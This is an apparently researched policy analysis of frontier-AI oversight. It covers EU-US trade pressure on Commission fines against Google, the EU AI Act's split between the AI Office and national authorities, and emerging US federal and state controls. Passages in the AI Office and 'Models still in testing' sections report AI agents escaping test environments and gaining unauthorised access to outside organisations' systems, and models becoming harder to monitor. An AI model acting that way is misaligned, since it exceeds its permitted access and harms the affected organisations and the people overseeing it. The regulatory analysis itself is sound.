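On 1 September 2025 the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, was about to fine Google under ordinary competition law over its advertising technology. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, and the Commission put the decision on hold hours before the announcement (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025, *Google’s adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*). Washington had just agreed to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%, and some officials feared that a fine would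 delay the cut. The head of antitrust at the US Justice Department had also suggested a delay, though apparently to keep the case out of the trade talks.

The Commission denied that Šefčovič had stopped the fine and said that the investigation was "still ongoing" (Agence Europe's *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*). Three unnamed sources told Reuters that his questions had caused the delay (carried by Insurance Journal, 2025). The Commission then fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September (Macfarlanes' *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*). If the press reports are right, trade policy delayed a finished decision by four days. The early publicity may have made a longer delay too embarrassing.

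American pressure became more open in 2026. Two days before the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), 25 members of Congress called for trade investigations (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026). On 23 July, the day of the fine, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said it created "massive uncertainty" for American exporters (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

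The next day President Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, a US trade provision that allows tariffs in response to practices Washington considers discriminatory. He said he expected a "substantial TARIFF" on the EU (AFP, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026). He also predicted the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). A Google spokesman thanked the US government for its "engagement".

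In November the US trade representative proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The proposal followed a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026), so it does not show that Trump carried out his threat over the fines.

The US government's interest in Google resembles the Irish government's in Apple, since both want to protect companies that bring them money. But Ireland has to obey EU law and accept the votes of other authorities. The US can threaten European carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with the case, which gives their governments a reason to ask the Commission for restraint. A single national authority would be an even easier target if the US could aim its threats at one country, although the authority could truthfully say that it has no role in trade policy.

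### Counting the Commission's decisions

The Commission fined Google in July despite the warnings, which may still have made it more cautious in general. *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, Küsters's 2026 brief for the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a think tank in Rome, tried to measure this effect. Küsters used a database of official documents, maintained by researchers in Düsseldorf and Newcastle, that had 150 entries on the DMA in mid-May 2026. He compared the ten and a half months between March 2024, when gatekeepers' obligations took effect, and Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 with the sixteen and a half months that followed.

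| Type of document | Per month before | Per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 3.44 (36 in total) | 4.05 (67 in total) | +18% |
| Formal decisions | 1.34 (about 14) | 0.85 (about 14) | −37% |
| Press releases | 1.15 (about 12) | 1.63 (about 27) | +42% |
| Compliance reports | 0.67 (about 7) | 0.73 (about 12) | +9% |
| Other | 0.29 (about 3) | 0.85 (about 14) | +193% |

Multiplying the monthly rates by the number of months gives the totals by type. The Commission took about as many formal decisions after the inauguration as before it, but over a longer period. With numbers this small, the fall in the monthly rate could well be due to chance. If decisions arrived at random and at a steady rate, a fall this large would occur about one time in six, and more often in practice because the Commission tends to issue several decisions at once.

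The normal life cycle of a new law could also explain the fall. A regulator designates companies and opens its first cases early, then spends longer on each one. The Commission opened six of its seven non-compliance cases before the inauguration. Küsters also found that designation terms such as "subsidiaries" and "rebuttal" were more common in the earlier set of documents, and "dialogue", "effectiveness" and "model" in the later one. This change fits a maturing law at least as well as a timid regulator, and Küsters accepts that he cannot be sure of the reason from vocabulary alone. He also mentions a staff shortage as a possible cause of the fall.

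Küsters thinks the life cycle cannot explain why records of stakeholder workshops fell from 12 to 4. But these are raw counts, and some of the 12 workshops probably took place before March 2024, because only about three of the 36 documents from the earlier period are not decisions, press releases or compliance reports. If the count goes back to the start of the database in December 2020, workshops were about as frequent after the inauguration as before. The database also seems incomplete, since the Commission's 2025 round of workshops alone covered six gatekeepers.

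The Commission has issued at least six more decisions since mid-May: two fines and two technical specifications for Google, and the designations of two cloud services. Adding them raises the later rate only to about 0.9 a month, which is still below the earlier rate. Küsters says his figures are consistent with political interference but do not prove it. The events of September 2025 are stronger evidence because the reports identify the people involved and what they wanted.

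### What protects the ECB

The two central bodies have similar formal protection of their independence. The EU treaties forbid members of the Commission and of the European Central Bank's (ECB) decision-making bodies to take instructions from any government. The rules on appointment and removal differ more.

| Decision-makers | Who appoints them | Term | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish data protection commissioners | Irish government | Up to 5 years | Irish government, on limited grounds |
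| European commissioners | National governments and the European Parliament | 5 years, renewable | Parliament (all together) or the Commission's president (individually) |
| ECB Executive Board | EU heads of state or government | 8 years, not renewable | Court of Justice |
| Governors of national central banks | Each state | At least 5 years | Each state, subject to review by the Court of Justice |

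Members of the ECB's Executive Board cannot serve a second term, but a European commissioner who wants one needs the support of a national government. The Court of Justice has also enforced the protection of national central bank governors. Latvia suspended its governor in 2018 on suspicion of taking a bribe from a bank, and in 2019 the Court annulled the suspension because Latvia had not produced enough evidence.

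The Commission's independence is harder to enforce in court. Judges can annul a decision that the Commission took mainly for an improper purpose, but Küsters notes that the standard of proof is high. A delay is harder still to challenge, because there is no decision to annul.

The ECB's independence is most vulnerable where national representatives vote. Governors of national central banks hold 15 of the 21 votes at any meeting of the Governing Council, and national members also have a majority on the Supervisory Board. Some governors run the institution that used to supervise their country's banks, and several of them together could tolerate leniency towards one another's banks. The Council must give written reasons for blocking a draft decision, which discourages this, but the ECB does not publish how members vote, so outsiders cannot check whether it happens. Supervision nevertheless became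 stricter on average, though a few banks could still have received favours.

The ECB has not faced the US pressure that the Commission faces. Most of the banks it supervises are European and it does not negotiate tariffs, so a US president has had little reason to threaten it. If it supervised OpenAI and Google, its treaty protection against government orders might not prevent governments from punishing European exporters.

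### Capture through expertise

Supervisors can also come to share the firms' views without government pressure. This is likely in frontier AI because few people outside the developers have worked on the most capable models. The AI Office hires some of its specialists from industry, and many of those on temporary contracts will need another job within a few years. EU staff rules let the Commission forbid a departing official to take a conflicting job for up to two years. A much stricter ban would deter candidates who already accept far lower pay than in industry.

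In studies of banking, Haselmann and colleagues suspected that this "revolving door" had an influence in Germany, but Agarwal and colleagues found no support for that idea in the United States.

The firms' control of information may be a greater danger. TikTok gave the DPC a wrong account of where it stored data, and X left Grok out of its risk reports to the Commission. Companies can mislead regulators in these ways even when the regulators aren't friendly to them. A frontier developer designs and runs many of the tests that show whether its own model is dangerous, and a supervisor who relies on the results also accepts the developer's choice of what to test. Former employees of a developer are among the best placed to notice what is missing, so hiring them may reduce this form of capture, though it also increases the risk of divided loyalty.

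The ECB rotates staff to keep them from growing too close to a bank, and appoints the coordinator of each joint supervisory team for three to five years. Rotation breaks personal ties and lets an official compare one firm's answers with another's. It also means losing knowledge of the firm, which would be a serious loss in AI because each developer has its own tools and ways of testing. Rotation would do little about assumptions that the whole industry shares, since an official who moved from supervising Anthropic to supervising OpenAI would meet many of the same ideas. The ECB also chooses coordinators from outside the bank's home country. That would matter less in AI because EU officials are unlikely to favour an American developer out of national loyalty, although a French official might favour Mistral.

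### The AI Office and the case for an agency

The AI Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. It has no board or budget of its own, and its head is a Commission official. The AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but the AI Office's independence is that of the Commission as a whole. The Commission decides whether to fine a model provider, so the trade commissioner could object to a fine, as Šefčovič reportedly did in Google's case.

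The Commission also wants American companies to invest in European AI. Küsters points out that the Commission needs the cooperation of the firms it regulates for its AI Continent Action Plan, a programme for building up the industry. Some of the AI Office's teams promote AI rather than supervise it. Soares reports that, before the enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". They addressed their appeal to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, whom a foreign government would also lobby.

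The Office sent its first formal requests for information a month after Trump's threats, so it has not stopped work. However, fining OpenAI would test its independence much more than requesting information does.

Küsters proposes moving DMA cases to an independent authority with fixed-term leaders and a protected budget, modelled on the ECB. He argues that the AI Office has the same structural weakness as current DMA enforcement. Zenner and Koomen also want an independent agency for the EU's digital laws. But the treaty article behind the ECB's supervisory powers covers only finance, and every member state would have to agree to add a similar article for AI.

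Without a treaty change, an agency would have to stay within the Meroni doctrine, under which an institution can delegate only clearly defined powers whose use a court can strictly review. It cannot delegate broad discretion, because that would shift responsibility for policy to a body the treaties do not provide for. The doctrine comes from a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two outside bodies run a scheme to subsidise imported scrap metal, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levy it had to pay.

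The Court has since applied the doctrine less strictly. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator keep an emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share will fall), because the law set precise conditions for using it. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority is also an agency, and it will be able to fine banks. An AI agency could therefore probably test models, demand documents and fine a company that missed a deadline or lied.

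Judging whether a developer has done enough about a systemic risk is the hard part. The AI Act states the duty to address such risks in broad terms, so the decision involves the discretion that Meroni restricts. Lawmakers could write more detailed rules for the agency to apply, but these would soon be out of date.

Banking offers a compromise. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up the plan for winding up a large failing bank, but the plan takes effect only once the Commission has endorsed it. Under a similar rule for AI, an agency would propose decisions and the Commission would have final approval. A commissioner who wanted to stop a fine for the sake of a trade deal would then have to overrule the agency's written findings, which is harder to do quietly than postponing an announcement. The agency's board would also have to be designed carefully, because national supervisors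 who hold votes on it may protect one another, as they did in the Danske Bank case.

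## How the EU AI Act divides supervision

The EU's AI Act has both a central supervisor and national ones. It distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model, which can power many products, and an AI system, which is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission supervises the companies that provide models, while national authorities supervise most systems.

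### Who supervises models and systems

Article 88 of the Act makes the Commission, acting through the AI Office, the only supervisor of model providers. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models released before then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

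Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which oversees AI systems on its territory, investigates breaches and imposes penalties. Representatives of the 27 states meet in the AI Board, which advises and coordinates. Unlike the European Data Protection Board, it does not settle cases by binding vote.

In July 2026 the EU moved the boundary between the two levels with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It published them on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and the AI Office's new responsibilities began on 2 August. The final text, released by the Council of the EU (2026), makes the AI Office the only supervisor of:

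- systems based on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group;
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when the same company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

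The preamble justifies the change by citing the reach of these systems and the Commission's existing role in supervising models. A further, practical argument is that a developer can put a safeguard in either the model or the chatbot around it, so an official who could examine only one might misjudge both.

Supervision within the Commission is still divided. Grok is part of X, so the AI Office now supervises it as an AI system while other Commission officials investigate X under the DSA. According to the AI Act's preamble, the assessment of a system built into a large platform starts from the platform's own DSA risk reports, but X left Grok out of three of those reports. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission may have to ask X for the same documents twice.

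### A chatbot and a hiring tool

Orrin, a hypothetical American developer, releases a model and runs its own chatbot on it. Kadra, a hypothetical Polish software company, pays to use the same model in a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act classes such tools as high-risk and sets stricter rules for them.

| Product | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises an employer using it |
|---|---|---|
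| Orrin's model | AI Office | – |
| Orrin's chatbot | AI Office | National authority |
| Kadra's hiring tool | National authorities | National authority |
| A hiring tool made by Orrin | AI Office | National authority |
| A hiring tool built into a very large professional network | AI Office | National authority |

Suppose Kadra's tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The Polish authority can investigate Kadra, and so can the authorities of other countries where Kadra sells the tool. But the cause may lie in Orrin's model, and only the Commission has power over that model. The national authority has to cooperate with the Commission's AI Office. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, an early 2026 study by the think tank interface, found no clear guidance on how the two would run a joint investigation.

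If Orrin itself sold the tool, the Polish authority could not open a case against it. It could send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office would have four months to agree to act or explain why it would not. Data protection authorities have had no such deadline for the Irish authority's draft decisions, but they can outvote that authority. National AI authorities cannot vote to make the AI Office act or impose a higher fine.

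Orrin's and Kadra's tools would have to meet the same rules under different supervisors. Orrin would deal only with the AI Office, while Kadra might deal with several national authorities that read the law differently. This favours Orrin, the larger company, unless the AI Office proves much stricter than the national authorities. How strict each will be won't be clear for some time, because the amendments postponed the high-risk rules for hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

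### From dialogue to recall

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice. It says that these talks will continue, and perhaps intensify, now that the Office has formal powers. The Office can use those powers when the talks are not enough.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
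|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and answers | Since 24 August 2026 |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model or have experts test it | None |
| Measures | 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Binding commitments | 93 | Make a provider's own offer binding and close the matter | None |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

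If a company does not answer an information request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. Mätzler notes that the requests sent in August were titled "Simple request for information".

The Commission can evaluate a model when a provider's information is insufficient or when the Scientific Panel, its group of independent experts, sends a formal alert about a systemic risk. Before the evaluation, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. Christoph compares the binding commitments available at the next stage to those in EU competition law, where a company promises to change its behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding a breach. This can work quickly. Under the DSA, the Commission took less than four months to secure TikTok's promise to withdraw its rewards scheme. If the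 commitments are vague, though, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid a confrontation.

The Scientific Panel's alerts matter because national authorities cannot open a case against a model provider. An alert lets people outside the Commission formally raise a risk with it, although the Commission does not have to order an evaluation in response. The panel can have up to 60 members, with one to three from each member state. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, experts from outside the EU and its closest partners can fill at most a fifth of the places, or 12 on a full panel. This limit applies to experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, although much of the expertise in the field is American or British.

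The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The Office may learn more from these channels than from providers' reports, because an engineer who sees a developer skip a test has no reason to describe the omission favourably.

The AI Office has some stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge's review is as limited as it is for ECB inspections. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can also make a company that breaks the rules pay the full cost of its supervision and enforcement. It must publish its decisions on fines and commitments, whereas Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not publish the promises it obtained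 about training on private messages.

The three powers over models that Christoph describes do not include on-site inspections. Even for AI systems, the right of entry covers only premises in the EU, and most frontier developers do their research in the United States. The AI Office can require a developer in California to provide documents, but it cannot search the developer's offices there for documents the developer left out.

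The procedure for fines is still unfinished. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine over a system, counted from the end of the breach if the breach is continuing. The Commission's draft rules of October 2026 would restart this period after any of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. This would protect other firms' secrets, but a company that loses its case could argue in the EU courts that it was unable to defend itself properly.

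### Signing the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in detail how a provider can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories, and Meta is the best-known developer that has not signed.

Providers can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act if the Commission judges the Code adequate, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they comply. Providers that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other providers to expect more, and more detailed, requests for information. The ECB also examines some banks more closely than others, but mainly because of their size and risk, and a signature is weak evidence of how risky a developer's models are.

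OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, promising to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk was no longer acceptable. Both later had to answer questions about agents that reached outside organisations. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three research and campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Without such checks, the Commission could end up giving signatories extra trust merely for good paperwork.

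### No lead state to choose

A frontier developer cannot choose its supervisor under the AI Act by choosing where to put its European office. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission is always the developer's supervisor. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary moved its data protection cases from Rome to Dublin, but having that subsidiary does not change who supervises OpenAI's models.

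Where a company has its office or legal representative still has minor effects on the supervision of its systems. The AI Office sends the host state's authority a copy of each information request, tells it about inspections in advance and passes on reports of serious incidents. It can also ask national authorities to gather evidence on its behalf or, with their agreement, to lend it experts and investigators. The host state is therefore kept informed and may help, but it does not control the case.

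Each national authority oversees the systems on its own market, and companies like Kadra have no lead authority. A company therefore cannot escape a strict regulator by moving its headquarters, though it can decide not to sell in that regulator's country.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its enforcement powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. The companies had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

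The Office sent questions about safety to only some of the most advanced developers. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor what customers do with a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the digital commissioner, said the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

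Zenner and Koomen estimated that 10–14 companies provide general-purpose models, but the copyright questions alone went to 30. With 30 providers, the AI Office's compliance and safety teams have fewer than two and a half people for each. Most of the 30 are probably small and need little attention, but the Office still has to read their replies.

By then the Commission also had several incidents to deal with. In May, OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In July, OpenAI disclosed the hack of Hugging Face, and over the summer Anthropic reported that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Google announced in September that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies.

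According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI did not send the Commission the report that the Act requires on the May incident. The duty to report already applied in May, but nobody yet had the power to enforce it. Even a central supervisor can easily miss a failure if it depends on companies to report their own.

In October the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Without a central supervisor,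 national authorities would probably have asked for the same facts separately, or left the questions to whichever state had a victim.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, it had not announced any formal proceeding, evaluation or fine under its new powers over models.

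Four months without a formal case is not unusual for the Commission. It took about as long to open its first DSA case, though it was much quicker under the Digital Markets Act. If a case against OpenAI took almost two years to reach a fine, as the DSA case against X did, the decision would come around the end of 2028. Customers would probably have stopped using the models involved by then, so early commitments or a quick order to reduce a risk would do more for safety than a fine.

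### Models still in testing

The agents escaped from tests inside the companies, so the possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model before its release. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The Act partly supports this reading, because it requires a provider to notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release.

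Critics reply that the AI Act is a product law. Its scope depends on "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and it exempts research activities. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Other lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing entirely outside the Act.

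The Commission may try to avoid the problem by focusing on the companies' risk management. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's questions about what the companies have changed since would fit that approach. A developer that could not contain a model in a test may also have misjudged the risks of the models it already sells, and the Act clearly covers those models. The critics' argument is much stronger for a model that a developer uses only in its own research and never intends to release.

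Even if the Commission wins the argument, it cannot use its toughest measures, withdrawal and recall, on a model that nobody has bought. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests measures that would also apply to the next test, such as restricting models' internet access until the developer has fixed its safety problems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are adequate and that the AI Office mainly lacks resources and political backing.

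If OpenAI or Anthropic challenged a decision on this point, the EU courts would settle it for all 27 countries. In data protection, national judges would have ruled first and might have disagreed with each other for years. But the question matters more than most that a single national authority faces, because a ruling against the Commission would leave no European AI supervisor for incidents in testing.

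### Slow progress in the member states

The member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, one week before the deadline, 13 had not announced any and 21 had not submitted a law to implement the Act. In France, ministries and regulators reportedly argued for months over who should get which powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill, and early elections slowed the work in Germany.

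By early 2026, nine states had formally designated their authorities, ten had proposals and eight had announced nothing official, according to interface. Of the 19 with designated or proposed authorities, 17 divided the work among existing regulators. France planned to involve 14 bodies, Ireland and Latvia 13 each, and Germany and Hungary two each. Only Lithuania and Poland chose a single market surveillance authority. Lithuania gave the job to its communications regulator, while Poland planned a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI).

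Poland's digital ministry argued for one authority on much the same grounds as supporters of central supervision in the EU. AI specialists are scarce, and regulators building separate teams would compete for them. The ministry wanted an independent body with its own office of 100 staff by 2027, at a cost of about €105 million over ten years.

Poland's finance ministry objected that the AI Act does not require a new agency. It first suggested giving the work to a unit of the digital ministry, and later to the telecoms regulator. As a compromise, the draft law of February 2026 keeps the planned AI commission, KRiBSI, but gives it no office of its own and has the digital ministry's employees do its technical work. The ten-year cost fell by 38%, to about €65 million.

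The draft requires KRiBSI's members and the employees who work for it to act independently. But an earlier version gave KRiBSI's chair sole control over personnel matters in its unit, and the February draft returned that control to the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. Officials who investigate a company for KRiBSI would therefore depend on a government ministry for their careers. The banking research on joint teams suggests that such an arrangement can affect how thoroughly people investigate.

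Poland's draft also lets companies ask for a binding opinion on how the Act applies to their product. Kadra would find this useful before spending money on a new tool. But a Polish opinion would presumably not bind German or Spanish authorities. If many states issued their own opinions, these could entrench national differences before the AI Board had a chance to discuss them.

For frontier developers, these delays matter less than they would under data protection law, because the AI Office supervises their models and most of their own products. The delays matter more for companies that build on those models. Since August 2026, for example, a company that offers a chatbot has had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. If the company uses another developer's model and its chatbot is not part of a very large platform, enforcement falls to the national authority,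 so a state that has not set one up has nobody to enforce the rule.

The missing authorities also make it harder for states to influence the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a breach has to send its request to the Office through its country's single point of contact, which most states had still not named by March 2026. The authorities that do exist differ widely in background. Only some states have given data protection authorities a role in market surveillance, so Kadra might have to explain its hiring tool to a privacy expert in one country and a telecoms engineer in another.

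Delays in some member states have already helped postpone the high-risk rules in all of them. The preamble to the 2026 amendments gives the late creation of national authorities as one reason for the postponement, along with the lack of technical standards. A job applicant in a country that created its authorities on time will wait 16 months longer for protection, partly because other governments did not.

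## Federal and state oversight in the United States

Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so American authorities can, if the law allows it, search their offices, question their staff and examine their unreleased models and weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need to run a copy of a model). The European Commission lacks this reach. Every country that uses the models therefore has an interest in who supervises their developers in the United States.

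In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew both. The order cut off users around the world, and the US government did not need any other government's agreement to issue it. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT affected only people in Italy.

A developer's home country can also influence what other supervisors see. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the administration's unpublished rules for new models stop developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. If they do, the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute might be unable to test a model until it is on sale.

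### California and New York

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so the first binding rules came from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and, with each new model they release, explaining how they applied it.

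California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also regularly send the Office a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such models. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

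New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee them within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. This office is closer to a supervisor than anything in California's system, where one office receives reports and a prosecutor can sue. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

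There is little evidence yet on how either state enforces its law. New York cannot act before January. California keeps incident reports confidential, though its Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, which relies on such companies for jobs and tax revenue much as Ireland does. California still regulated them before any other state did, which counts against the assumption that home states are always lenient. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states' most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Even so, the states' written rules for AI are now stricter than the federal ones, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found that federal bank examiners were stricter than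 state examiners.

### The order against state laws

The Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI before any federal rules existed to replace theirs. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and attempts to add similar language to the annual defence bill also failed. President Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December 2025.

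According to the law firm William Fry's *The executive order that proved Brussels right*, the order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to $21 billion of broadband funding. The order also told the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, to look for ways to use their existing powers to override state rules.

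A president cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. The task force's main argument is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. According to William Fry, legal scholars from across the political spectrum consider this argument "legally meritless" without new federal legislation. The threat to funding may have more effect, since a state that needs the money could give in before any judge rules.

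The order also asked White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal law that would override state laws. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the final version limited this request in ways an earlier draft had not, after opposition that included Republicans in Congress. Senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the order (Office of Sen. Schatz's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*).

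### Washington starts to intervene

According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock describes the model's cyber capabilities as unprecedented.

In June Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also called for a clearinghouse where companies could share information about software vulnerabilities. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. An analysis published by Just Security argues that it could not have created one, because a mandatory system needs authority from Congress and the courts would quickly block one without it.

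But the government could already use export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version open to the public, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

OpenAI followed on 26 June, confirming that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" but considered it the best route to wider access.

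### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are voluntary, and at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

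The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

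The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents accessed systems in unexpected ways over the summer, so the accord addresses a real problem. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, whereas the ECB sends its own inspectors into a bank.

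| Measure | Date | Who oversees it | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | Federal agencies | No, it instructs the agencies |
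| Order on pre-release access | June 2026 | Federal agencies | No, according to its text |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Commerce Department | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | The companies' boards and auditors, in contact with the task force | No |

### Licensing without a licensing law

Conner argues that the administration has created a licensing system in practice, whatever the June order calls it. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer is unlikely to release a powerful model if officials have asked it to wait. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, which is not an opponent of the administration, made the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026) when Trump signed the order, and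 considered the events of June proof.

The argument is convincing about the pressure on developers, although it rests mainly on two cases from one month. It also fits with Just Security's legal point that the June order could not lawfully require approval. The government can still ask for cooperation under the order and use export controls against a company that refuses.

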